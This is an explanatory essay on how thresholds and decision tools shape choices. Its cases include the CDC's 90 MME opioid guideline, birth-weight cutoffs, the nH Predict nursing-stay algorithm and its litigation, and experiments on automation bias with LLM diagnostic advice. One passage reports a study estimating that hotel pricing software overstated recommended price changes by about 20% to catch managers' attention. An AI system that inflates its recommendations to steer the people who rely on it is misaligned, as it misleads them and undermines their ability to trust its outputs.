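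The studies also include reductions that had nothing to do with the guideline, since Agnoli and colleagues used records going back to 2008, so they are better evidence of the danger of lowering a long-term dose than of how many people the CDC's number harmed. By 2022 the CDC considered the danger serious enough to advise against abrupt or rapid reductions except in life-threatening situations. For patients who had taken opioids for a year or more, it suggested cutting the dose by no more than 10% a month.

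### The case for limits

Opioid prescribing quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, and so did overdose deaths involving prescription opioids. Doctors were free to use their judgment throughout that period, and many judged badly. A limit can also help a doctor who wants to refuse a patient's request for a higher dose, much as the legislature's recommendation may have shielded Kentucky judges from blame for releasing defendants.

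There was also little evidence that high doses helped. In the one trial the CDC found in 2016, doctors raised doses more freely for one group than for the other. The groups ended up on averages of 52 and 40 MME a day, with no difference in pain or function. The trial had only 140 participants and the doses were close together, so it could easily have missed a benefit. But a later review found that patients on 50 to 90 MME had only slightly less pain than those on lower doses, a difference below the review's threshold for even a "small" effect.

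The argument for limiting new prescriptions is even stronger, because patients often don't need all the pills they receive. In a survey of emergency patients who went home with opioids, 92.5% had pills left over, and about half of all the pills went unused. Other people can take leftover pills. Several studies found that surgical patients who received fewer pills did not report more pain or ask for more refills.

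Of the 12 studies that HHS found on how prescribing limits affected patients, most showed no change or a modest improvement, and one showed a small increase in pain after knee surgery. But none measured suicidal thoughts, and counting return visits misses patients who suffer at home without going back.

Lewis Nelson, who had advised the CDC on the 2016 guideline, warned that weakening its recommendations would lead to more addiction and overdoses, according to Pain News Network's *More Than Just CDC Opioid Guideline Needs Changing*. He was mainly concerned about longer first prescriptions, which have little bearing on patients like Higginbotham, who had been taking opioids for 14 years. Much of the harm seems to have come from using a number meant to guide decisions about raising doses as a target for lowering them.

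### What changed after the CDC's warning

In 2019 the three people who wrote the guideline criticized others' "inflexible application of recommended dosage and duration thresholds" in *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing*. They also criticized policies that led doctors to stop opioids suddenly or dismiss patients. O'Reilly's *How the CDC's opioid prescribing guidance went astray* quotes Patrice Harris, then president-elect of the American Medical Association, as saying the misuse was so widespread that "it will be hard to undo the damage".

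The CDC's 2022 revision took the dose numbers out of the recommendations. It now advises doctors to avoid raising a dose above levels "likely to yield diminishing returns." Several of the CDC's advisers had feared that readers would treat any number in the main text as an absolute rule, but agreed that doctors needed benchmarks. The CDC therefore kept 50 MME in the supporting text as a point at which to pause and reassess, and no longer gave 90 as a threshold. It also asked insurers, health systems and medical boards not to build rigid standards on the guideline.

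Arizona amended its law in April 2022, keeping its limit of 90 MME but adding exceptions, including one for some prescriptions for chronic intractable pain, according to the ADEA (2022), an association of dental schools. Minnesota also changed its law in 2022, and Colorado removed restrictions on treating chronic pain in 2023, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes such limits.

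In 2025, Illinois went further than the CDC, which had only told doctors that they could exceed the number, and tried to make exceeding it less risky. Its law bars anyone from requiring a health care provider to taper a stable patient's medication solely to meet a dose threshold, as long as the patient is following the treatment and not suffering serious harm. The law also requires a court order or subpoena for access to the state's prescription records, according to KevinMD (2025), a site for commentary by doctors and patients.

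Medicare changed less. In 2026, its drug plans still had to flag prescriptions that brought a patient to 90 MME a day, according to AMCP's *CMS Issues Memorandum on New Opioid Safety Edit Submission Guidelines*. For 2027, CMS kept the seven-day limit for patients new to opioids and allowed plans to block claims at 200 MME or more.

The idea that 90 had been a limit also persisted. *2016 vs 2022 CDC Practice Guidelines*, from the Texas state health department (DSHS), describes the 2016 advice as "a strict upper limit of 90 MME/day". Olinger (2026) reported in *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say* that doctors and patient advocates were still saying in June 2026 that government rules left some people in pain without relief.

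### Newborns just under 1,500 grams

A threshold can change treatment even when nobody enforces it. Doctors classify a baby who weighs less than 1,500 grams as having "very low birth weight". The cutoff is a convention. The risk of death falls gradually as weight rises, so a baby of 1,490 grams is almost as healthy as one of 1,510.

*Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle, Kowalski and Williams, 2010) compared American babies just below and just above the birth-weight threshold. Hospitals spent about $4,000 more on babies just below it than on those just above, for whom the average was about $40,000. About 5.5% of the babies just above the threshold died within a year, and the rate just below was about one percentage point lower. The slightly smaller babies seem to have been more likely to survive because they received more care.

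Rounded weights cast doubt on this result. Hospital staff often record a convenient number, so unusually many babies are recorded at exactly 1,500 grams, just above the line. In 2011 Barreca, Guldi, Lindo and Waddell showed that these babies had unusually high death rates, perhaps because hospitals that round weights tend to serve poorer families or have less equipment. When they left out the babies closest to the line, the survival advantage became much smaller.

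Almond and colleagues replied that the advantage was smaller without these babies but still large, and that it held up in hospitals with less advanced newborn care. The second finding would make sense if staff with less experience of very small babies relied more on the category. Still, the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers treat a small group of babies with doubtful weights.

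### The four-hour target for pneumonia

In the early 2000s, researchers found that older pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours of reaching the hospital were slightly less likely to die. Medicare and the main organization that accredits American hospitals then began to measure how often each hospital met the four-hour target. Hospitals responded to the target because their published scores depended on it.

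The target gave doctors a reason to treat before they were sure of the diagnosis. Waiting for an X-ray could lower the hospital's score, but giving antibiotics to a patient who didn't have pneumonia did not. *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar et al., 2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital with suspected pneumonia in 2003 and in 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, while the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%.

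A before-and-after comparison at a single hospital can't rule out other causes. But in 2007 the medical societies that write the pneumonia guideline dropped the time limit for the first antibiotic dose and recommended giving it in the emergency department. Medicare later relaxed its target to six hours, then retired it. The CDC may have had such episodes in mind in 2022 when it asked insurers and health systems not to attach performance incentives to opioid doses.

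### Guidelines in malpractice cases

A patient who sues for malpractice must usually show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused an injury. Expert witnesses explain the standard to the court and can cite a guideline as evidence of it, but in most American courts the guideline doesn't settle the question. A doctor who exceeded 90 MME could argue that the patient needed the higher dose, and staying below that threshold wouldn't guarantee a successful defense.

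Either side in a malpractice suit can use clinical guidelines as evidence. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams and colleagues, 1995) examined 259 claims and found that guidelines played an important part in fewer than 7%. In those cases, patients' lawyers used them to show negligence more often than doctors used them as a defense. Departing from a guideline may therefore increase a doctor's legal risk more than following it reduces that risk, although both effects were rare.

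In the early 1990s Maine ran a program that let participating doctors defend themselves against negligence claims by showing that they had followed certain guidelines. Patients could not use the same guidelines to prove negligence. Doctors hardly ever invoked the defense, so the program provided little evidence about whether stronger legal protection would change how they practice.

Other evidence shows that the law can change how doctors practice. Some states that had judged doctors by local custom switched to a national standard. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Frakes found that the use of procedures such as cesarean sections moved toward the national average after the switch, closing 30–50% of the gap. Use rose in some states and fell in others, so doctors weren't simply doing more of everything to protect themselves.

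The overall effect of liability on treatment seems modest. Active-duty members of the US military could not sue over their treatment at military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber found in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) that this immunity reduced the intensity of hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

Opioid prescribers could lose their medical licenses or go to prison, as well as be sued for malpractice. Insurance usually pays the damages in a civil case, but it doesn't protect doctors from the other two penalties. The Supreme Court reduced the criminal risk in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which requires prosecutors to prove that a doctor knew a prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be. The ruling protects doctors who prescribe high doses in good faith, but it doesn't stop a medical board from investigating them.

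Doctors, like judges who set bail, also face lopsided blame. If a patient on 120 MME a day dies of an overdose, investigators can trace the prescription to a doctor. A doctor is much less likely to face legal trouble when a patient's pain gets worse after a dose reduction. Fear of blame would therefore push doctors toward lower doses even if the guideline had persuaded none of them.

Fear can't be the whole explanation, because prescribing began to fall five years before the guideline, and many doctors probably already believed they were prescribing too much. The new state laws may help show how much fear mattered. If doctors lowered doses mainly to protect themselves, stable patients in Illinois should now be more likely to keep their doses than similar patients in states without such a law. If doctors were persuaded by the evidence on overdoses, the law should make little difference.

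## How often officials and reviewers override working decision tools

A doctor who exceeded 90 MME usually left no central record of departing from the CDC's advice. But software can log each recommendation and what the user did next, so anyone with the logs can calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject. This rate can vary greatly within one tool. For example, the immigration officers often overrode advice to release people but almost never overrode advice to detain them.

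The rate also depends on whether doing nothing counts as rejecting the advice, as it does for hotel managers who use pricing software.

### One click to accept a hotel price

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) examines millions of price recommendations at nine hotels. An outside company's software suggested a price for each room and arrival date, and a hotel manager made the final decision. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to choose a different price they had to open other screens and type it in. If they did nothing, the old price stayed in place.

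Managers adopted only about a fifth of the software's new price recommendations, although they copied the recommendation 84% of the time when they changed a price. They changed the price of a given room and date only about once a month, while the software revised its recommendation about four times as often. For every 100 new recommendations, managers therefore made about 25 changes, about 21 of which copied the recommendation.

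The share of managers' price changes that copied the recommended price rose to 95% when that price differed from the current one by more than 10%, although managers might be expected to check a large suggested change more carefully than a small one.

Garcia and colleagues explain this by separating the effort of looking at a price from the effort of working out a better one. On a quiet day, a manager looks even at small suggested changes and has time to set a different price. On a busy day, only a large change seems worth looking at, and the manager has no time to work out an alternative. Large changes get less independent thought because they are the only ones that busy managers deal with.

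This gives the software company a reason to exaggerate. If the best price has risen from $100 to $105, a recommendation of $106 is more likely to get the manager's attention than one of $105. Using a model of how the company and the managers behave, Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software overstated price changes by about 20% overall, and by between 5% and 50% at individual hotels. Managers seem to have allowed for some exaggeration. When they set prices by hand, a 1% change in the recommended price went with a change of only 0.72% in the price they chose.

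Ignoring the software probably cost the hotels money. In the model, the managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1–2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices would have reduced those losses by 4–36%, depending on the hotel, and about 80% of the gain would have come from updating prices more often. Managers often had good information of their own but rarely used it. They rarely followed the advice mostly because changing a price took effort, so their low rate of following it is weak evidence of whether they thought the software was wrong.

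### What nH Predict calculates

A badly chosen room price costs a hotel some revenue. The software nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. If an insurer stops paying too soon, the patient may have to go home before being able to walk.

Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer receives a fixed payment for each member and provides Medicare benefits. After leaving the hospital, some members go to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay. A private insurer saves money when a member leaves the facility sooner.

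The health news site STAT investigated nH Predict in a 2023 series, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. The software estimates a patient's length of stay and gives a target discharge date by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of 6 million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has owned the software's maker, naviHealth, since 2020.

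The estimated length of stay becomes a recommendation only if somebody treats the predicted date as the day to stop paying. If similar patients stayed an average of 17 days, some may have stayed 12 and others 25. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut off many people too early, even if the average was right.

There is also a good argument for having such a number, because for decades nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as they could, sometimes billing Medicare for care that was unnecessary or never delivered. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth, told STAT that the idea behind it was "totally correct" because it rooted out waste. He sold the company in 2015 and said he couldn't comment on how UnitedHealth used it. In March 2023, STAT reported that naviHealth had published no scientific study of how well the algorithm worked in practice.

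### UnitedHealth's account of who decides

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool" that helps families and staff plan for a patient's discharge. A naviHealth spokesperson had earlier said that the tool's predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

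According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still needs the care, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. UnitedHealth says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

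According to UnitedHealth, the software makes no recommendation about coverage, so a medical director would have nothing to override. Coordinators use it to help choose the date for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies. They can pick another date if their clinical judgment suggests one. In describing the tool, UnitedHealth mentions no form or approval that they need for this and does not say how often they do it.

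The review date could affect coverage even if every physician ignored the prediction. Suppose two patients both qualify for care until day 25, and each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending coverage. A patient reviewed only on day 20 has a 10% chance of losing coverage too early, while one reviewed on days 10, 15 and 20 has about a 27% chance. If a short prediction leads to earlier and more frequent reviews, it will produce more wrongful denials without changing how anyone judges a case.

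Earlier reviews also find patients who have recovered and no longer need to be there, and UnitedHealth says its periodic reviews are consistent with Medicare's requirements. But like the 620 line in mortgage lending, nH Predict can affect a decision by determining when somebody looks at the case, so it isn't enough to ask who signs the denial.

### A target of 1%

Later in its series, STAT reported that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees were under pressure to stay close to the projections or lose their jobs, according to the summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

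For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. As an overall target, though, it presumably applied to the average of many stays, which would let a coordinator make an exception for any one patient but not for many. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, or 340 days in total. To meet the target across all of them, the total can exceed the prediction by only 3.4 days. If one patient needs an extra week, the other 19 must together leave at least 3.6 days early.

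Such a target would be a clear example of a deviation cost. Coordinators can't deny coverage, but they choose when to review a case and whether to refer it to a physician, so a target would also help explain how they could affect the length of a stay. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a nonprofit that had reviewed such denials for more than two years, told STAT that the prediction "ends up being a hard-and-fast rule".

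STAT's reporters relied on internal documents and employees' accounts. UnitedHealth disputes the broader claim that the algorithm determines coverage. Senate investigators also mentioned performance goals tied to the algorithm, but they cited STAT's reporting, so their account isn't independent confirmation.

### Two patients and their predicted dates

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, went into a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

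According to records STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before the denial, while arguing that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that physicians never consider the prediction. But Walter was insured by Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth didn't yet own naviHealth, so her case is weak evidence about how UnitedHealth's physicians work now.

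Dolores Millam, a member of a UnitedHealthcare plan, entered a nursing home on August 3, 2020, with a broken leg and a doctor's order to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay. A couple of days after the predicted end date, she received notice that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying. She lost her first two appeals, the second to an outside reviewer that found no medical need for daily skilled care. In November, after she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000, a judge disagreed and ordered full payment.

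Millam's case is less one-sided than it first appears, because the outside reviewer, who didn't work for the insurer, also thought the coverage should end. STAT chose both cases because something had gone wrong, and patients who went home in good health on the predicted day had no reason to call a reporter or a lawyer.

For the same reason, a close match between predicted and actual stays would not show that the algorithm is accurate. A predicted discharge date can help bring about the discharge. When an insurer stops paying on day 17, many patients can't afford to stay until day 30. If the software predicted a stay of 16.6 days for one of them, the records will show a 17-day stay and the prediction will look excellent.

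### Appeals and the "90% error rate"

Appeals are another record of people overruling decisions. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces that figure to appeals. About 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, was correcting social media posts that presented the figure as a new finding.

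If 10,000 patients are denied coverage and 0.2% of them appeal, there are 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed. That is 90% of appeals but only 0.18% of all denials. We can't tell from these figures how many of the 9,980 patients who didn't appeal should have kept their coverage. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make 90% too high an estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong. But 0.18% is surely too low, since some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know how.

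Appealing a denial takes a lot of work. Millam's daughter estimated that she made 100 phone calls, and Medicare's appeals process has five stages. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, across all plans and types of care. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the time, so about one denial in ten was reversed. These figures cover decisions made with and without algorithms, so they can't show whether software made the denials worse.

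### Inside the Senate inquiry

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It deals mainly with prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for care. Most of its figures therefore concern admission to a facility rather than length of stay, which is the main issue in the dispute over nH Predict.

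| Medicare Advantage requests to UnitedHealthcare | Initially denied in 2019 | Initially denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Care after a hospital stay, all facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold while the overall rate barely changed. Subcommittee staff found no sign that better health had reduced members' need for such care. They did not show that nH Predict caused the rise, and they called the figures troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible.

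The timing is also unclear. The subcommittee's staff call 2022 the first full year in which naviHealth managed these admissions for UnitedHealthcare, but UnitedHealth told the court that naviHealth began providing some services for its plans in July 2019. UnitedHealth was also introducing other automation during these years. It told the subcommittee that patients had come to prefer care at home, partly because of the pandemic, but that would better explain a drop in requests for nursing facilities than a rise in denials.

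One document, a January 2022 presentation, connects the algorithm to admissions. According to its notes, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. UnitedHealth replied that the notes were wrong if they implied that the algorithm decided admissions. The company later said in a court filing that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023. This suggests that they used it for some part before then, although the company says its physicians never relied on it to deny a request.

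The subcommittee also obtained minutes about two other tools. One, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, points a doctor or nurse to relevant evidence in a patient's file. The minutes describe it as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case". When committee members asked about bias, they learned that the reviewer was responsible for checking the evidence. In tests, the tool saved six to ten minutes per review. Reviewers might otherwise have spent that time searching through the file or noticing something the software had missed.

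The other tool approved some requests automatically and held back the rest for human review, but it could not deny any. Even so, UnitedHealthcare found in early testing that denials increased. The company attributed this to reviewers finding evidence against approval that they had missed the first time. If so, the software made reviewers better informed. Reviewers may also have taken the software's holding back a case as a hint to deny it. Denials would rise either way, so the increase is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

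The subcommittee's staff recommended stronger rules to stop predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers. They pointed out that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp recommendations even when software is used only for approvals.

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes before patients had to appeal, or to identify the patients least likely to challenge a denial.

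Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley returned to the subject in 2026, after federal inspectors reported that large insurers were still denying many requests for this kind of care. They wrote to Humana, another large insurer, to ask what it had done since October 2025 to keep predictive software from unduly influencing clinicians, and set a deadline of July 28. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Blumenthal's office, includes the letter and reports that UnitedHealthcare received a similar one.

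### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They filed the case in November 2023 and want to represent everyone whose benefits the company denied because of nH Predict.

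In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

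UnitedHealth describes the issue as whether it used nH Predict "in place of" physicians. That wording favors the company, because a physician who approved every date the software suggested would still have made the decisions, at least on paper. The plaintiffs may therefore need evidence of how physicians reached their decisions, as well as who signed them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to "supplant physician decision-making". The company must also produce records, going back to November 2017, on how care coordinators and medical directors are evaluated, paid and disciplined. These records could confirm or refute STAT's report of a 1% target. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the software's source code or underlying data.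 The court left the central question, whether nH Predict determines coverage, for later in the case.

The order also says the Senate report confirmed that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The figures show this rise, but they concern admissions, and the Senate staff did not establish that the algorithm caused it.

The case is still far from trial. In May 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, with the case expected to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Some of these dates may have changed since *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), which on September 1 extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to October 14 and required both sides to propose new dates for other steps.

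Elkins also allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer. The plaintiffs had opposed this in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), partly because the company wanted to add a new defense against their claim that members had overpaid for insurance. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, admits basic facts, such as Lokken's injury and the end of his coverage, but denies wrongdoing. It also notes that the court has not yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent anyone else.

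### What an override rate cannot show

Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 50 of them, a rate of 5%. In the first office, the software makes 50 mistakes, and the staff check every case and correct all 50. In the second, the software makes 200 mistakes, but the staff have time to check only a quarter of the cases, so they find and correct only 50. In the third, the software also makes 200 mistakes, and the staff notice them all, but each override requires a supervisor's signature, so they override only the 50 worst.

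An official who saw only the 5% figure couldn't tell the three offices apart. The first has an accurate tool and needs no reform. The second needs more staff or fewer cases. The third needs to make overriding easier, and hiring more people to check the tool would achieve little.

A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either. In the earlier experiment with an AI adviser that was usually right, about two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice. The hotel managers let most recommendations pass with no sign that they had considered them.

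Experts could judge a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation, including cases in which the staff had accepted it. This would show how many mistakes the staff had missed, though it would be less useful where experts disagree about the right answer. Researchers could also see whether overrides increase when they become easier. If the third office dropped the signature requirement, its override rate should rise quickly toward 20%, while the rates in the other two offices would hardly change. Known errors, such as the mistaken sentencing ranges in Maryland, provide another test.

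For nH Predict, the most useful evidence would be each patient's predicted and actual coverage end dates, from before and after any target took effect. If the actual dates moved closer to the predictions only once staff had a target to meet, more accurate predictions would be unlikely to explain the change. The senators asked Humana how long patients stayed, on average, before it told them their coverage was ending. That average could match the average prediction even if half the patients stayed a week longer than predicted and half left a week early.

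## Experiments on AI advice and on blame for rejecting it

Records of when people override a tool in everyday use rarely show how often the tool was wrong or what its users would have decided alone. Experimenters can control both by planting errors in the advice and giving different versions to different people. Other researchers ask volunteers to act as jurors and judge a doctor who followed or rejected an AI finding, to test whether rejecting it brings more blame than following it.

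Much of this research is about automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. But experts also make the opposite mistake of giving good advice too little weight.

### Doctors given wrong diagnoses on purpose

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors in three of the six diagnoses.

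*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who were offered flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors offered flawed advice got their first-choice diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

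If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases must have dropped by about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores in the three cases must have dropped by about 40 points.

The comparison group had correct advice, so these figures don't measure how often wrong advice misled someone. Suppose doctors working alone get 60% of difficult cases right, and that this rises to 90% with correct advice and falls to 50% with wrong advice. The two groups with advice differ by 40 points, but wrong advice has misled doctors in only 10 cases out of 100. The other 30 points come from the benefit of correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate this benefit from the harm done by wrong advice.

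An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation but shows how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

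### How often a right answer gives way

Researchers can find out whether advice has misled someone by recording the person's answer before showing the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each doctor answered 16 questions, then saw answers from CORA, a language-model program that cites medical sources, and could keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

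In 48 decisions, the doctor began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17, or 35%.

Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, doctors who saw no support for its answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one citation supported it. The citations may not have caused this difference, since doctors already leaning toward CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously.

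*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a lower figure for pathology. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes were wrong. The researchers therefore report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560).

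That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so it isn't comparable with the 35% for dermatology. Calculated the same way, the dermatology doctors' figure is 17 out of 736, or about 2%.

Whether advice helps overall depends heavily on how often it is wrong. CORA was right about seven times in eight on the 192 questions that three doctors had rated. Suppose it had been right only half the time, like the flawed advice in Pakistan, and the doctors had reacted the same way. A doctor who makes 71 of 100 decisions correctly unaided would see wrong advice in about 35 of those 71 and give up the right answer in about 13. The doctor would also see correct advice in about 15 of the other 29 and fix about 9 mistakes. Accuracy would then fall by 3 or 4 points, whereas CORA's actual answers raised it by 12. This estimate assumes that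 the program's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, but it shows why a trial with many planted errors can't show whether a working tool does more harm than good.

### Biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested biased recommendations on 528 American adults recruited online, not on professional recruiters. Participants had four minutes to read five resumes for a job, such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper, and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified: two were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

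Without AI, participants chose two white candidates for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the non-white candidates. About half the choices would have favored white candidates anyway, so recommending only white candidates changed about 41 choices in 100, or 81% of those it could have changed.

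Participants also followed the AI when its bias was less extreme. When about 74% of its recommendations for high-status jobs went to white candidates, participants favored white candidates 75% of the time.

The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without rejecting a better one. Those who had no strong preference may have used it to break a tie. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people pass on a tool's bias than that they give up their own judgment. Passing on the bias is still a serious problem, because an employer who breaks every tie in favor of the same group discriminates against the other.

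A low opinion of the software did not fully protect participants from its influence. Those who called its recommendations poor were still much less likely to favor white candidates for high-status jobs after it had recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience did not clearly change people's decisions.

### Experts who undervalue good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the AI's estimated probabilities. Seeing the probabilities did not improve their performance on average, but seeing patient information that the AI lacked did.

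Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the estimate to 50%. If the AI then flags the scan because of the same shadow, the doctor has learned nothing new. A doctor who counts the flag as separate evidence of equal strength will raise the estimate to 80%. Double counting makes doctors too confident when the AI's prediction matches their own view, and underweighting makes them too slow to change their minds when it doesn't.

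Early trials of language models also suggested that doctors were failing to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though the model did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two later trials with better results. In one, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, AI advice improved diagnosis. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

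The dermatology doctors sometimes ignored correct advice from CORA and sometimes followed wrong advice. CORA had the right answer in 171 of the decisions they had first got wrong, but they adopted it in only 110, which left 61 mistakes uncorrected. Following wrong advice added 17 mistakes. Warning these doctors to trust CORA less might have made them less accurate.

People who know less seem to gain more from good advice, as we would expect if they are learning from it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses of rare blood diseases helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

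Experts can also catch many of an AI system's errors. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists said that 6.5% of a model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (details the model made up). They usually spotted these, and supervised use of the model led to fewer errors overall.

### Who mock jurors blame

Doctors may have a reason to follow AI advice they doubt if they expect more blame for rejecting it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 with a sample of American adults. The analysis used 1,356 responses after exclusions, mainly of people who failed a comprehension check.

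Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 milligrams. Her doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

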